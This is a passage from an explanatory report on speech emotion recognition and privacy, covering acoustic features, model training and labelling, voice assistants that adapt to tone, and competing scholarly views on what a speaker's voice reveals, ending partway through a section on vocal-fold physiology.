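# Speech emotion and privacy: what speakers can and cannot conceal from voice systems

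## How a voice system gets an emotion out of speech

Speech emotion recognition (SER) software assigns an emotion label or score to a recording of speech, based largely on how the person speaks. Linguists call the melody, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech its prosody, and it can differ greatly each time someone says the same sentence. A person who speaks a command to a phone or a kitchen speaker chooses the words and intends the device to have them. The recording also captures the prosody, whether or not the speaker thought about it, and a company can use it to infer a mood the speaker never stated. The inference can be wrong, and the speaker may not welcome it even if it is right.

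Researchers studied emotion in the voice long before the software existed. Psychiatrists began analysing patients' voices with electroacoustic instruments early in the twentieth century, and systematic research programmes followed in the 1960s (Scherer, 2003, *Vocal communication of emotion*). Engineers took up the subject later, partly because they hoped people would accept talking machines more readily if the machines could respond to mood.

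Suppose a person says "turn off the light" to the same device twice, calmly the first time and irritably the second, after it has failed to respond to two requests. Average pitch is 120 hertz in the calm recording and 150 hertz in the irritable one, which is also louder and a little faster. These figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

### Two paths for one recording

Speech-recognition software converts both the calm request and the irritable one into the same four words. Another program picks out "off" and "light" and turns off the light. An SER model takes the same audio but mainly scores how the words are spoken, so its output can differ sharply between two recordings with the same transcript.

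*Speech Command + Speech Emotion* (Aslan, Merritt and colleagues, 2025) describes a small game that runs both paths side by side. A player holds down a mouse button, tells two on-screen spaceships where to go, and releases the button. Whisper, a speech-recognition model, transcribes the audio, and a keyword search checks the transcript for six words, such as "red" and "left", that identify the target. An SER model also processes the audio and outputs three numbers. One spaceship uses only the transcript and flies straight at a fixed speed. The other flies to the same target, but the SER numbers change its speed and bend its path up or down, so the player can see in its movement how the command was spoken.

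The same pairing appears in *Speejis* (Aslan, Griggio and colleagues, 2025), a prototype that adds emojis to voice messages because a plain transcript loses the intonation. Its designers tested how short a segment could be before the emotion scores became unreliable, and settled on half a second. At that length, a command lasting a second and a half yields three readings. They also note that phones typically send audio to the cloud for transcription, whereas SER that relies on sound alone could run on the phone itself, so the recording need not leave the phone for emotion analysis.

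### Felt, displayed and inferred emotion

"The speaker's emotion" can mean three things: felt emotion, which the speaker experiences; displayed emotion, which is audible in the voice; and inferred emotion, which a system reports. A furious speaker who keeps a level voice displays little of their anger. Someone who raises their voice to be heard over a running tap displays something close to anger but may not feel angry.

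The distinction follows a model that Scherer adapted from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. An emotional state changes breathing, the vibration of the vocal folds and the movements of the mouth, and these changes leave measurable traces in the sound. Distance and noise remove some detail before the sound reaches a listener, who perceives what remains and draws a conclusion from it. That conclusion can be wrong because the state left no reliable trace, because noise destroyed the trace, or because the listener is mistaken about what a given voice means.

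Scherer had earlier found a clear case of mistaken belief in a study of personality. He recorded men in simulated jury discussions and asked other people to judge their personalities from the voice alone. The judges identified extroverts correctly. They also largely agreed that men with resonant, warm, low-pitched voices were emotionally stable, but voice pitch had no relation to stability in that sample. Agreement among listeners is thus poor evidence that they are right, which matters for software that learns from listeners. When Scherer published his review in 2003, nobody had yet tested the complete chain for emotion.

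### What the software measures

For decades research groups measured the voice in incompatible ways. Eyben, Scherer and colleagues (2016), in *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS)*, proposed a common list. They chose each measurement for its past success, its theoretical importance and its capacity to register bodily changes during emotion. The main entries are these:

| Feature | What the software computes | What it reflects in the body or the sound |
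|---|---|---|
| Fundamental frequency (F0) | Vibrations of the vocal folds per second, in hertz | How fast the folds vibrate, which depends partly on how tense they are; heard as pitch |
| Intensity | Energy of the sound, often weighted to match human hearing | Largely the air pressure that the lungs build up below the folds |
| Speech rate and pauses | Loudness peaks and voiced stretches per second; length of unvoiced gaps | How fast the speaker produces syllables, and how long the speaker stops |
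| Jitter | Differences in length between successive vibrations | Unsteady timing of the folds; heard as roughness |
| Shimmer | Differences in peak strength between successive vibrations | Unsteady force of vibration |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | Energy in the tonal part of the voice against energy in the noisy part | Breathiness or hoarseness, for example when air escapes between the folds |
| Formants | Frequency, width and strength of the lowest resonances | The shape of the throat and mouth, which tongue, jaw and lips alter |
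| Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) | A few numbers that summarise how energy spreads across frequencies, on a scale modelled on the ear | The overall colour, or timbre, of the sound |

Eyben and colleagues express pitch in semitones, the steps between neighbouring keys on a piano. The scale is logarithmic because people hear pitch in ratios. The rise from 120 to 150 hertz is 12 × log2(150/120), or about 3.9 semitones. Someone whose calm voice is at 200 hertz would have to go up by 50 hertz instead of 30, to 250, to rise by the same 3.9 semitones.

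The software takes these measurements many times a second, on short overlapping slices of the recording. A classifier needs a list of fixed length, however long the command was, so the software then summarizes each curve with statistics. In the Geneva set, the average and relative variation of 18 basic measurements give 36 numbers. Pitch and loudness get eight more statistics each, such as their range and the steepness of their rises and falls, which brings the total to 52. Four averages from unvoiced stretches and six measures of timing bring it to 62. An extended version adds the first four MFCCs and a few other descriptors, for a total of 88. Eyben and colleagues left out the higher MFCCs because they presumably help more to identify speech sounds than to describe the voice.

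Most items on this list are more useful for detecting how aroused a speaker is than for telling good moods from bad. Scherer suggests that pitch, energy and speech rate mainly track arousal, and that pleasantness has more effect on voice quality and articulation, which researchers had measured far less often. A speaker could say "turn off the light" in a high, loud, fast voice when either delighted or angry.

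Different kinds of anger sound different. Scherer separates hot anger, an explosive rage, from cold anger, which the speaker subdues or controls. He suspects that studies of "anger" contradicted one another partly because researchers did not specify which kind they had recorded. When Eyben and colleagues sorted the emotions in one collection of acted speech into high and low activation, they put hot anger in the high group and irritation (cold anger) in the low group with sadness and relief. The pitch rise in the running example is therefore only one way to sound irritated. The same speaker might say the command quietly through closed teeth, and a system that looked for raised pitch would find none.

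### Labels and scales

An SER system can output a category, such as "angry", "sad" or "neutral", or positions on scales. *Usefulness of Emotional Prosody in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) defines the three usual scales. Arousal runs from calm to excited or agitated. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant. Dominance is the degree of control or power that goes with an emotion, with confidence near the top and helplessness near the bottom. The irritable command would probably score higher than the calm one on arousal and lower on valence.

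The dominance scale helps distinguish anger from fear, which are both unpleasant and activated but differ in how much control a person feels. The scale does not always add much in practice. Eyben and colleagues dropped it from their analysis of one collection of talk-show speech because the dominance ratings rose and fell so closely with activation.

Scales suit changes within an utterance better than categories do, because a score can change gradually instead of switching from one label to another. Designers can also turn scores back into labels. Both prototypes described above look up the valence and arousal values in a table of 22 emojis and display the one that fits. The user then sees a face with a definite expression but not the scores behind it, which may have been near the border between two faces.

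### Three generations of method

The oldest of the three approaches feeds hand-built measurements to a classifier. Eyben and colleagues used a support-vector machine, an algorithm that treats each recording as a point in a space with one dimension per measurement and looks for the boundary that best separates, for instance, high-arousal recordings from low-arousal ones. A new recording is labeled according to which side of the boundary it falls on. Other teams used much longer lists, up to 6,373 measurements, which often scored somewhat better on the collection they came from. But long lists also make the classifier more likely to fit the quirks of its training data, and Eyben and colleagues consider them nearly impossible to interpret. With 62 measurements, an engineer has some chance of tracing a "high arousal" label back to pitch and loudness.

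For their main comparison, Eyben and colleagues also rescaled every measurement speaker by speaker, subtracting that person's average and dividing by that person's usual spread. A pitch of 150 hertz then counts as high or low relative to that person's normal speech. A household device could build such a baseline from months of commands in one voice, while a single call from a stranger gives a phone system much less data for one.

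Self-supervised speech encoders, which learn from recordings without human labels, replaced the hand-built list. The best known is wav2vec 2.0. *Efficient Finetuning for Dimensional Speech Emotion Recognition in the Age of Transformers* (2025) describes such encoders as the foundation of many modern SER systems, because the features they learn outperform the Geneva set.

Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition*, explain how such a model is trained. In the first stage, called pre-training, the training program hides parts of each recording and adjusts the encoder until it can use the surrounding sound to predict what is missing. To do this well, the encoder must capture a lot about the structure of speech. The recordings, which needed no emotion labels, were audiobooks, telephone calls and parliamentary speeches, with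 more than 400,000 hours used for one encoder.

In the second stage, fine-tuning, Wagner and colleagues added a small output layer and trained the model further on podcast speech scored for arousal, dominance and valence. The training portion of that collection is 62 hours long, a tiny amount compared with the pre-training data.

The finished model takes in the raw waveform. If the irritable command lasts 1.5 seconds, the first layers convert it into about 75 lists of 512 numbers, one for every 20 milliseconds. A stack of 12 or 24 transformer layers then recalculates each list using all the others, so the way the speaker said "turn" can change the numbers for "light". The model averages the results over the whole command and reduces them to three numbers between 0 and 1, one each for arousal, dominance and valence. No separate step computes jitter or speech rate. Wagner and colleagues publicly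 released their best model, and both prototypes by Aslan and colleagues run on it.

The encoder greatly improved predictions of valence, the scale on which acoustic methods had been weakest. Wagner and colleagues traced the gain to linguistic information. The model had picked up some of what people were saying without a transcript, so words and manner cannot be neatly separated. *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* (2022) tested this effect with synthetic sentences that kept prosody neutral and varied only the sentiment of the text. Valence scores changed with positive and negative wording, and with negation, while arousal and dominance scores did not respond to the wording. A speaker who says "turn off the stupid light" in a flat voice might therefore still get a lower valence score because of the words.

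The newest systems are audio language models, which are large language models that take sound as input. A typical one has three parts, according to *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). An acoustic encoder converts sound into vectors, and a projector maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents text. The language model then processes the sound and any written instructions together.

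Before these models, an assistant that used a language model was usually a cascade in which a transcriber produced text, the language model answered it, and a speech synthesiser read the answer aloud. The transcript left out tone, so designers had to run an SER model alongside to capture it. In an end-to-end audio language model, tone can reach the part that composes the reply without a separate emotion module. How much tone gets through depends on how the model encodes sound. Luo and colleagues warn that models that compress sound into a limited set of discrete tokens risk discarding acoustic cues, while models that keep continuous vectors preserve more of the speaker's manner.

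The main change for privacy is that the system no longer needs to produce an emotion score. The spaceship speeds up because of an arousal value, which a programmer could print, log or delete. An audio language model might answer the irritable command with an apology and the calm one with a plain confirmation, without ever writing down the word "irritated". An engineer could take emotion out of the older design by switching off the SER model, but an audio language model has no separate emotion component because the same vectors carry both the words and the tone.

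### Voice assistants on sale in 2026

Google has published the most detail about how its assistant handles tone. It announced its current models for spoken dialogue on 15 September in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026). The Extended Thinking version runs Gemini Live, the spoken mode of Google's consumer assistant, according to *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* (Li, 2026).

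Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, a manual for developers, describes how an app sends raw audio directly to the model at 16,000 samples a second. A transcript of the user's speech is optional, and the developer has to request it. The model therefore receives the full recording, including prosody.

The model's use of prosody is harder to establish. Google's manuals describe a setting called "affective dialog", which adapts the style of a reply to the user's tone and expression. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* limits it to an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with native audio, and adds that the section on it "doesn't apply" to Gemini 3.8 Live. The newer model may always adapt to tone, or it may no longer offer the feature. Google states that 3.8 Live includes a related feature, which lets the model stay silent when a remark does not concern it, but makes no similar statement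 about adapting to tone.

Permanent adaptation seems more likely, given how Google promoted the model's predecessor. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, Wu and Ding (2026) announced in March that the new model had better "tonal understanding". They wrote that in Google's customer-service product it recognised pitch and pace more effectively than the 2.5 model, and that it adjusted better to a user's frustration or confusion. The same model went into Gemini Live and into Search Live, a spoken form of Google's search engine that opened in more than 200 countries and territories that week. For developers, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* lists "acoustic nuance detection" among the things the company had optimised the model for.

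Developers control the affective dialog setting. They include it in the message that opens a session with the model, so ordinary users see a switch only if the developer builds one.

Amazon has made similar claims. Engadget's *Alexa+ is a smarter, more conversational AI version of Amazon's digital assistant* reported from the company's 2025 launch event that the model behind Alexa+ can detect tone and mood and respond accordingly. GeekWire's *Amazon enters real-time AI voice race with Nova Sonic* covered a speech-to-speech model that Amazon offers separately, and gave the example of an angry caller who hears a calm, steady voice in return. Amazon also advertises tone settings that let Alexa+ customers make Alexa sound "Brief", "Chill", "Sweet" or "Sassy", but these don't change how the system interprets the customer's voice.

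These are mostly product announcements that show what the companies want the systems to do. They include no data on how often users were actually frustrated when a system adjusted for frustration.

### Where the training labels come from

An SER model learns from recordings that people have labeled with an emotion. One common method is to tell actors which emotion to portray. For the Berlin Emotional Speech Database, a very widely used German collection, ten professional actors spoke ten short sentences in each of seven states, including anger, boredom and fear, and each recording's label is the state the actor was told to portray. The sentences were deliberately bland, such as a remark that the cloth is lying on the fridge.

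The Berlin database's collectors then played more than 700 recordings to 20 listeners and kept the 494 that enough listeners found natural and in which at least 80 per cent recognised the intended emotion. The standard version of the database therefore contains emotion that is easy to hear. This filtering was most likely to remove ambiguous performances, which may resemble everyday speech more closely.

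Scherer views acting more favourably than many critics do. He argues that because listeners recognise portrayals reliably, the portrayals must overlap with normal expression, or they would not be credible. He also argues that every public expression is to some extent a portrayal, since people manage how they come across. An actor who recalls a real event may also feel some of the emotion while speaking. For one French-language collection, a director helped each actor find a personally relevant scenario for this purpose. Scherer concedes that actors may exaggerate obvious cues, miss subtle ones and follow convention. Nobody can tell afterwards which recordings were made with real feeling, and they get the same label either way.

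The other common method is to record people who are not acting and have listeners rate the recordings. The Vera am Mittag collection contains 947 utterances from a German television talk show about friendship crises, fatherhood and love affairs. The guests did not know at the time that scientists would analyse their voices. Raters heard each utterance and picked one of five pictures for each scale. The researchers converted the choices to numbers and averaged them, weighting each rater by how certain they were.

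Recordings of children talking to a robot dog come closer to household commands. Eyben and colleagues report that 51 children aged 10 to 13 gave spoken directions to Aibo, a Sony pet robot, believing that it was obeying them. A hidden operator controlled the robot and sometimes made it disobey to provoke a reaction. The children's emotions were spontaneous, and they were instructing a machine that did not always cooperate, much like someone repeating a command to a smart light that stays on. But the label given to each word, such as "anger", "emphatic" or "neutral", is a judgement of how the speech sounded, not a measurement of how annoyed the child was.

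Ratings like these determine what a modern model's scores mean. Wagner and colleagues used podcast recordings rated from 1 to 7 on each scale, converted the ratings to a range from 0 to 1, and trained their model to match them as closely as possible. A valence output of 0.3 for the irritable command is therefore an estimate of the rating that listeners would have given it. If listeners tend to hear a certain accent or a naturally rough voice as hostile, a model that copies their ratings perfectly will make the same mistake.

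Labels from acting or rating describe displayed emotion at best, not what the speaker felt. An actor's label records the emotion the actor was told to portray, and a rater's label records a listener's impression. Researchers can get closer to felt emotion by inducing it in a laboratory, with distressing films or difficult tasks under time pressure, and recording people while the effect lasts. Scherer notes that the induced emotions are often weak, and that researchers cannot assume one film puts everyone in the same state, because people appraise the same event differently.

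## Four views of what a speaker exposes

Such labels cannot show what a speaker felt, so people disagree about what a company learns when its software scores a command as irritable. There are four main views. On the exposure view, the voice reveals what the speaker feels. On the performance view, the voice is a display that the speaker manages for an audience. Supporters of the misreading view deny that sounds correspond reliably to feelings, and they worry about machines that label people anyway. Supporters of the useful-signal view think that tone helps machines respond well and that people should be able to share it on fair terms. Several researchers have supplied arguments for more than one view.

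### The exposure view

Darwin and Freud both believed that suppressed feelings escape through the body. In *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*, Ekman and Friesen (1969) turned this idea into a theory of which movements escape control, and why. They call behaviour leakage when it reveals what a person is hiding, and a deception clue when it shows only that the person is hiding something. Suppose a patient insists that they feel well and smiles while tearing at a fingernail. An observer who concludes that the patient is distressed has seen leakage, while one who only finds the smile unconvincing has seen a deception clue.

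The theory depends on the feedback people get about their movements. The face moves fast, forms many distinct patterns and is hard to hide, so other people watch it and comment on it. Their reactions teach people to keep track of their facial movements, which lets them suppress or fake them. Legs and feet move slowly, make few distinct movements and are often out of sight. Hardly anyone remarks on them, so people learn little about how their own feet move and rarely disguise it. Ekman and Friesen conclude that people leak most through their legs and feet and lie best with their faces, although the face also leaks through expressions too brief for most observers to notice.

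Ekman and Friesen tried out the theory by showing people silent films of psychiatric patients. One woman, recovering from acute psychosis, claimed that she was no longer disturbed, but her interviewer and her psychiatrist believed that she still was. Of the 27 people who saw only her face and head, 70 per cent described her as "cheerful", compared with 11 per cent of the 28 who saw only her body. 33 per cent of the face group described her as "confused", compared with 53 per cent of the body group. The evidence is thin, because Ekman and Friesen could be confident about what a patient was concealing in only three interviews and did not establish which movements revealed it.

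Ekman and Friesen's theory covers faces, hands and feet, so it applies to the voice only by analogy. Speakers choose their words carefully because listeners react to them. Listeners also object to a sharp tone, but they don't comment on a rise in jitter, the slight variation in pitch from one vocal cycle to the next. By Ekman and Friesen's reasoning, speakers should therefore learn to control loudness and pitch fairly well, and should leak emotion mostly through finer changes in voice quality.

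Scherer's 1995 conference paper, *How Emotion Is Expressed in Speech and Singing*, describes a bodily mechanism for vocal leakage. Scherer calls the changes that physiology forces on the voice "push effects". Muscle tone tends to rise when the nervous system prepares the body for action, and pitch rises with it. These effects are largely involuntary, and Scherer expects them to be graded, with pitch rising in step with the muscle tension that electrodes record. The irritable speaker's pitch could rise from 120 to 150 hertz even if they don't want to sound irritated.

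Listeners can also form an impression of a speaker's mood without understanding the words. Scherer and two colleagues took questions from recorded conversations between civil servants and members of the public, and made them unintelligible by shuffling short pieces of the audio or playing it backwards. Much of the emotional meaning remained as long as voice quality was still audible. A program could presumably use the same cues, although the experiment did not test whether the listeners' impressions matched what the speakers felt.

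Aslan and colleagues, who built the spaceship game, apply the argument to machines. They consider it difficult or impossible to give a spoken command without exposing emotion, unless the speaker is skilled enough to mask it by deliberate acting. They add that the user also indirectly exposes the emotion to everyone with a stake in the machine. People talking face to face usually know whether the occasion is work or leisure, but the context is less clear when they talk to a device. The study did not test these claims. Its 14 participants rated how the two spaceships behaved, and nobody measured what the participants felt.

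Engineers who build emotion filters, which alter speech to make emotion harder to infer, start from a similar worry. Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle (2019), in *Emotionless*, note that household devices have too little computing power to analyse speech well, so they send it to a company's servers. They say the company could then infer personal information, including mental state, stress, smoking habits and signs of Parkinson's disease. They also cite an Amazon patent on using the voice to detect emotions and target content accordingly. They fear that such inferences will end up in user profiles and affect decisions as serious as whether someone is suitable for a job. Their program makes emotional speech sound neutral before it reaches the servers.

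Leakage theory in its original form offers limited support for these worries. Ekman and Friesen confined it to encounters in which someone is focused on deceiving or detecting and has something important at stake, and they excluded white lies. Most people who speak sharply to a voice-controlled lamp are hiding nothing. A deceiver may also leak guilt or fear of discovery rather than the original secret. According to a National Academies Press chapter on detecting deception, the method depends on the assumption that people who knowingly deceive enter a different psychological state from people who tell the truth. Push effects give the exposure view a firmer basis for everyday commands because they require only that an emotion arouses the body.

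### The performance view

Scherer pairs push effects with "pull effects", in which social expectations draw the voice towards a particular sound. A receptionist who answers the phone brightly on a bad morning is aiming for the tone callers expect.

Many pull effects come from display rules, the conventions about who may show which emotion to whom. In Ekman and Friesen's account, a display rule can lead a person to intensify an expression, tone it down, neutralise it or cover it with a different one. The rules vary with the culture, the situation and the person's role, age, sex and status, and some families have their own. Someone might say "turn off the light" softly because a child is asleep, or with exaggerated exasperation to amuse a partner, and in either case the voice may not match how annoyed the speaker is.

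Pull effects may dominate in ordinary speech. In *Acoustic Markers of Emotions Based on Voice Physiology*, Patel, Scherer and colleagues (2010) state that display rules shape most emotional expressions. Purely physiological expressions, they say, are infrequent and often brief, and tend to be "affect bursts", or sudden, spontaneous sounds. They warn that in whole sentences, social expectations may override the body's effects on the voice. They therefore asked ten actors to express emotions on a single "ah", hoping to get closer to push effects. If they are right, a groan before "turn off the light" would reveal more of the speaker's raw feeling than the command itself.

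Scherer, Banse and colleagues (1991), in *Vocal cues in emotion encoding and decoding*, also consider the voice to be under strong social control, as the face is. Scherer later added that people try hardest to regulate very intense emotions, such as hot anger and despair. Speakers would then most heavily control how they express the feelings that they might most want to keep from a company.

The broader inspiration is the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described everyday life as a series of performances. *Nonverbal Behavior and Self Presentation* (1992), a review written three decades later, organises dozens of experiments around that idea. Goffman thought people learn these performances so thoroughly that they don't plan them and could not say in advance what their eyes and bodies will do. A machine therefore receives what speakers have learned to show to a certain kind of audience, often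 without noticing, and not only what they chose to show.

The psychologist Alan Fridlund goes further, arguing in *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later* that human facial displays work like animal signals and serve the displayer's momentary "intent" toward others. *Strategic Expression*, a UC Santa Barbara news article about this work, says more simply that facial expressions stem mainly from intentions, not feelings. Crivelli and Fridlund are more careful in *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence*, where they deny that displays are fixed read-outs of either emotions or intentions. They describe displays as tools for changing what other people do, which work because they give others some idea of what the displayer may do next.

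Crivelli and Fridlund also reject display rules. The concept presupposes a genuine expression underneath the social one, and they complain that researchers invoke it only when people fail to make the expected face. The dispute matters for privacy because a genuine expression covered up by display rules might partly leak out, whereas the idea of leakage doesn't apply if there is no such expression.

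Push effects make this account of faces harder to extend to voices, because bodily arousal can raise a speaker's pitch even when there is no one to influence. The theory can still apply to speech addressed to a device, since Crivelli and Fridlund allow for audiences that are imaginary, virtual or even inanimate, provided that the person treats them as agents. Irritation in a third request to a smart light could be a negotiating move, roughly a warning that the speaker will otherwise get up and use the switch.

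Someone who accepts all of this can still object to emotion inference, because the speaker put on the display for the device or the people in the kitchen, and the recording may reach an employer or an advertiser. Researchers call this context collapse, the merging of audiences that a person would normally keep apart.

### The misreading view

Both views so far assume that a listener can work out something definite from a voice, whether a feeling or a social aim. Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023), in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, doubt that nonverbal behaviour can be decoded to give such definite meanings. They argue that language has three properties that nonverbal behaviour lacks: sentences contain claims that people can check, words have fairly stable meanings, and grammar determines how words combine, so that "the bear killed the man" differs from "the man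 killed the bear".

Their main example is a friend who scowls when someone asks about the weather. She may mean that the weather is bad or that the question is silly. She may have more important things on her mind, or still be upset about yesterday's argument. An observer needs evidence beyond the scowl to tell which. A loud, high-pitched "turn off the light" is just as ambiguous. The speaker could be annoyed with the light, in a hurry, or trying to be heard over a running tap.

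Patterson and colleagues write mostly about posture, distance and faces. Russell, Bachorowski and Fernández-Dols have the same doubt about voices too. They remark that the idea that emotional expressions express emotions "is a tautology, but may not be a fact".

The best-known evidence for the misreading view also comes from faces. Western viewers see a gasping face as a sign of fear, but Crivelli and Fridlund report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see it as a threat. This result held across several ways of asking and fits local carvings more than a century old. They also question why earlier researchers declared facial expressions universal when, in the few older tests of that claim, people's answers matched the predicted emotion about half the time. They note that nobody has called right-handedness universal, although about 90 per cent of people are right-handed. In a 2019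 review, again mainly about faces, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reached the compatible conclusion that people express one emotion in many ways and use similar movements for different emotions.

The results for voices are somewhat better than this critique suggests. Scherer found that in about 30 studies up to the early 1980s, listeners identified the intended emotion around 60 per cent of the time, roughly five times the rate expected from guessing. In a later study using German actors, listeners in nine countries were right 66 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell as the listeners' language became less similar to German, even though the recordings contained no real words. Most of these studies used actors and had listeners choose from a list of emotions, which Scherer concedes is easier than recognising an emotion in its own right. People evidently share many conventions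 for what acted anger sounds like, but it is much less clear that a tired person at home follows them.

Critics of the technology worry about what happens after a machine produces a label. Luke Stark and Jesse Hoey, who study the ethics of emotion in AI, argue that nobody should take computer scientists' word that their models yield the truth about human emotions. In the preamble to the EU's AI Act, lawmakers cited "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion inference. Patterson and colleagues complain that discredited beliefs about nonverbal behaviour have spread to AI start-ups and security agencies.

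An emotion label can harm a speaker whether or not it is right. Companies act on the label because they have no access to the feeling itself. If a system labels someone with a naturally rough voice as hostile, a call centre may treat them as a difficult customer, and they have only their word to dispute it. If the label is right, the company knows something the person never volunteered. Better accuracy would reduce only the harm from false labels.

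### The useful-signal view

People use tone to get things done. "Turn off the light" can mean "when you have a moment" or "right now", and an assistant that works only from a transcript cannot tell which. Aslan and colleagues make the most direct case for using tone, in the same paper that warns about exposure. They treat tone as another kind of gesture, drawing on Richard Bolt's "Put That There", an early demonstration in which a computer combined spoken commands with pointing to work out what the user meant.

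Participants in the spaceship game found the spaceship that responded to their tone more stimulating than the one that followed only their words, rating them 1.2 and −0.3 on a scale from −3 to 3. One participant wanted to keep the responsive spaceship looking happy, and another compared it to a Tamagotchi, an electronic pet. But participants found the responsive spaceship less dependable, rating it −0.46 against 1.4 for the other, although both carried out commands equally well. When one participant yelled "stop", the spaceship sped up, because the program had no "stop" command and treated the shout as high arousal. The study had 14 participants, who played a simple game with no time to practise. It supports the case for using tone in play but provides little evidence on whether tone would improve an assistant that people rely on.

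Aslan and colleagues also expect tone to help machines offer more adaptive assistance. The benefits for disabled users are uncertain. Many people who cannot easily use a keyboard can control a device by speaking. But if the device also responds to tone, users have to be able to vary their tone, and Aslan and colleagues warn that some will doubt they can do so as required. A person whose illness has flattened their speech could find such a device harder to use than one that ignores tone.

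Health monitoring may be the most persuasive use. Aslan and colleagues note that researchers have used speech to diagnose depression, Alzheimer's disease and Parkinson's disease. Ekman and Friesen hoped that leakage theory would help therapists notice distress that patients concealed or denied. Midway through treatment, one of their patients said in an interview that she was doing well, then broke down near the end and admitted that she was not. She later left hospital, and her depression returned within a few months. A system that detected a change in such a patient's voice at home might prompt a doctor to call in time.

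Aloufi and colleagues count inferences about mental state and Parkinson's disease among the threats to users. The same inference could go to a doctor whom the patient has asked for help or to a company that sells advertising. Supporters of the useful-signal view therefore want rules about who receives the inference, what they may do with it and whether the speaker can refuse. They can add that blocking all emotional information could also do harm, because a filter that hides a user's irritation from advertisers might also remove the panic from a call for help.

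### Where the views are compatible

Push and pull can act on the same utterance. Scherer explains this with the psychologist Karl Bühler's scheme, in which a sign can be a symptom of the sender's state, an appeal to the receiver, and a symbol of some object or event. A vervet monkey's alarm call is all three, since it comes from a frightened animal, makes other monkeys flee, and differs for eagles and snakes. An irritable command to a device can similarly be both a symptom of annoyance and an appeal to hurry up.

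The two influences can also oppose each other. Scherer gives the example of a speaker whose arousal pushes pitch up while an effort to seem in control pulls it down. Suppose that irritation would raise a speaker's pitch from 120 to 150 hertz, and that the effort to sound calm takes off 20. Another speaker with the same normal pitch is only mildly irritated, by 10 hertz' worth, and makes no effort to hide it. To simplify, treat the effects as amounts that add up:

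observed pitch = normal pitch + push − pull

Strongly irritated and restrained: 120 + 30 − 20 = 130 hertz

Mildly irritated and unrestrained: 120 + 10 − 0 = 130 hertz

A program that knows only the observed and normal pitch cannot distinguish the two speakers, because one equation does not determine two unknowns.

Measuring voice quality and intonation might also help. Scherer suggests that voice quality varies gradually with the state of the body, while intonation works through conventional combinations of melody and grammar. In one of his studies, listeners found questions more polite and agreeable when they had the usual melody for their grammar, falling for "where" or "why" questions and rising for yes-or-no questions. A tense voice with a polite melody might therefore indicate both arousal and an effort to manage it.

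The misreading view is compatible with some of this. *Social regulation of emotion* describes a minimal consensus among researchers that emotions may come with expressive behaviour and that people often interpret such behaviour as a sign of emotion. Someone who holds the misreading view can accept both statements and still deny that a machine can infer a person's feeling from a single recording.

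People who fear exposure and people who fear misreading can also work together, because a wrong inference can still invade privacy. Suppose a voice-controlled lamp labels a woman with a heavy cold as depressed, and her employer sees the label. She isn't depressed, but her employer has begun to speculate about her mental health. To correct the mistake, she has to disclose something else about her health.

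The performance and useful-signals views also overlap. Crivelli and Fridlund think their approach suits artificial intelligence and social robots because it requires no claim about inner states. A device could treat a third, louder request as a sign that the user is about to give up, and could check the connection to the bulb without classifying anyone as angry. This would also answer part of the misreading critique, because the device can check a prediction about what the user will do next against what the user then does, but it cannot check a label for a feeling this way. The record of such predictions would still be personal data that someone could misuse.

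### Where they part

The remaining disagreements come down to six questions:

1. Does a spoken command carry what the speaker feels? The exposure view requires push effects to show up in short, routine commands, and not only in experiments that put people under stress. The performance view predicts that habit and audience will account for most of what a listener can hear.
2. Can machines read emotion in the voices of strangers? The misreading view predicts poor results outside the collections on which engineers trained the software. The useful-signal view can tolerate mistakes, provided that they are cheap and the user can correct them.
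3. Can speakers hide a feeling by acting? If social performance is a lifelong habit, they should often succeed. If bodily arousal changes the voice involuntarily, some trace should remain, and comparisons of acted with spontaneous speech may show where to look for it.
4. Can software remove emotion from a voice? The builders of filters assume that they can take out the emotion and keep the words. Critics may reply that a filter defeats a particular classifier, which is different from hiding a feeling.
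5. Where does an inferred emotion go, and what do people use it for? The performance view makes the audience the central issue, and the case for useful signals collapses if a reading meant to improve a reply ends up with an insurer.
6. Do notice, consent and law give speakers control? Supporters of useful signals need the answer to be yes. Those who consider the inferences unsound can object that consent does not make a false label true, and those who fear exposure can ask how anyone consents to disclosing something they do not know their voice reveals.

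## Whether a spoken command carries what the speaker feels

The exposure view holds only if an emotion changes the speaker's body and that change alters the voice by more than the voice normally varies. Physiologists can explain in some detail how this could happen. There is less evidence on how large the effect is, and very little of it comes from people giving commands to machines.

### From arousal to a higher pitch

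*Voice Stress Analysis* (Van Puyvelde, Neyt and colleagues, 2018) divides voice production into breathing, phonation (the vibration of the vocal folds) and resonance in the throat, mouth and nose. When a speaker breathes out against closed folds, pressure builds beneath them until it pushes them apart. They close again and the cycle repeats.

The push effects that Scherer describes could act on this cycle in two ways. Arousal can make a speaker breathe harder, which raises the pressure below the folds. It can also make the cricothyroid, the muscle that stretches the folds, contract more strongly. Stretched folds are stiffer and spring back faster, so F0 rises. A branch of the vagus nerve controls the cricothyroid, and the vagus also helps regulate the heart, so researchers have looked for links between voice and heart activity. *Mapping the Neurophysiological Link Between Voice and Autonomic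 Function* describes a small experiment in which people held a steady sound during stressful tasks. Heart rate and F0 rose together, most of all during mental arithmetic.

Titze, Riede and Mau (2016), in *Predicting Achievable Fundamental Frequency Ranges in Vocalization Across Species*, model the folds as vibrating strings. The frequency of an ideal string is:

F0 = (1 / 2L) × √(σ / ρ)

Here L is the string's length, σ is the tension per unit of cross-section and ρ is the density. Stretching the folds raises the pitch, even though a longer string vibrates more slowly, because their tissue tightens out of proportion as it stretches. The extra tension raises the pitch more than the extra length lowers it. If the length stayed the same, a rise from 120 to 150 hertz would require (150/120)² times the tension, an increase of about 56 per cent.

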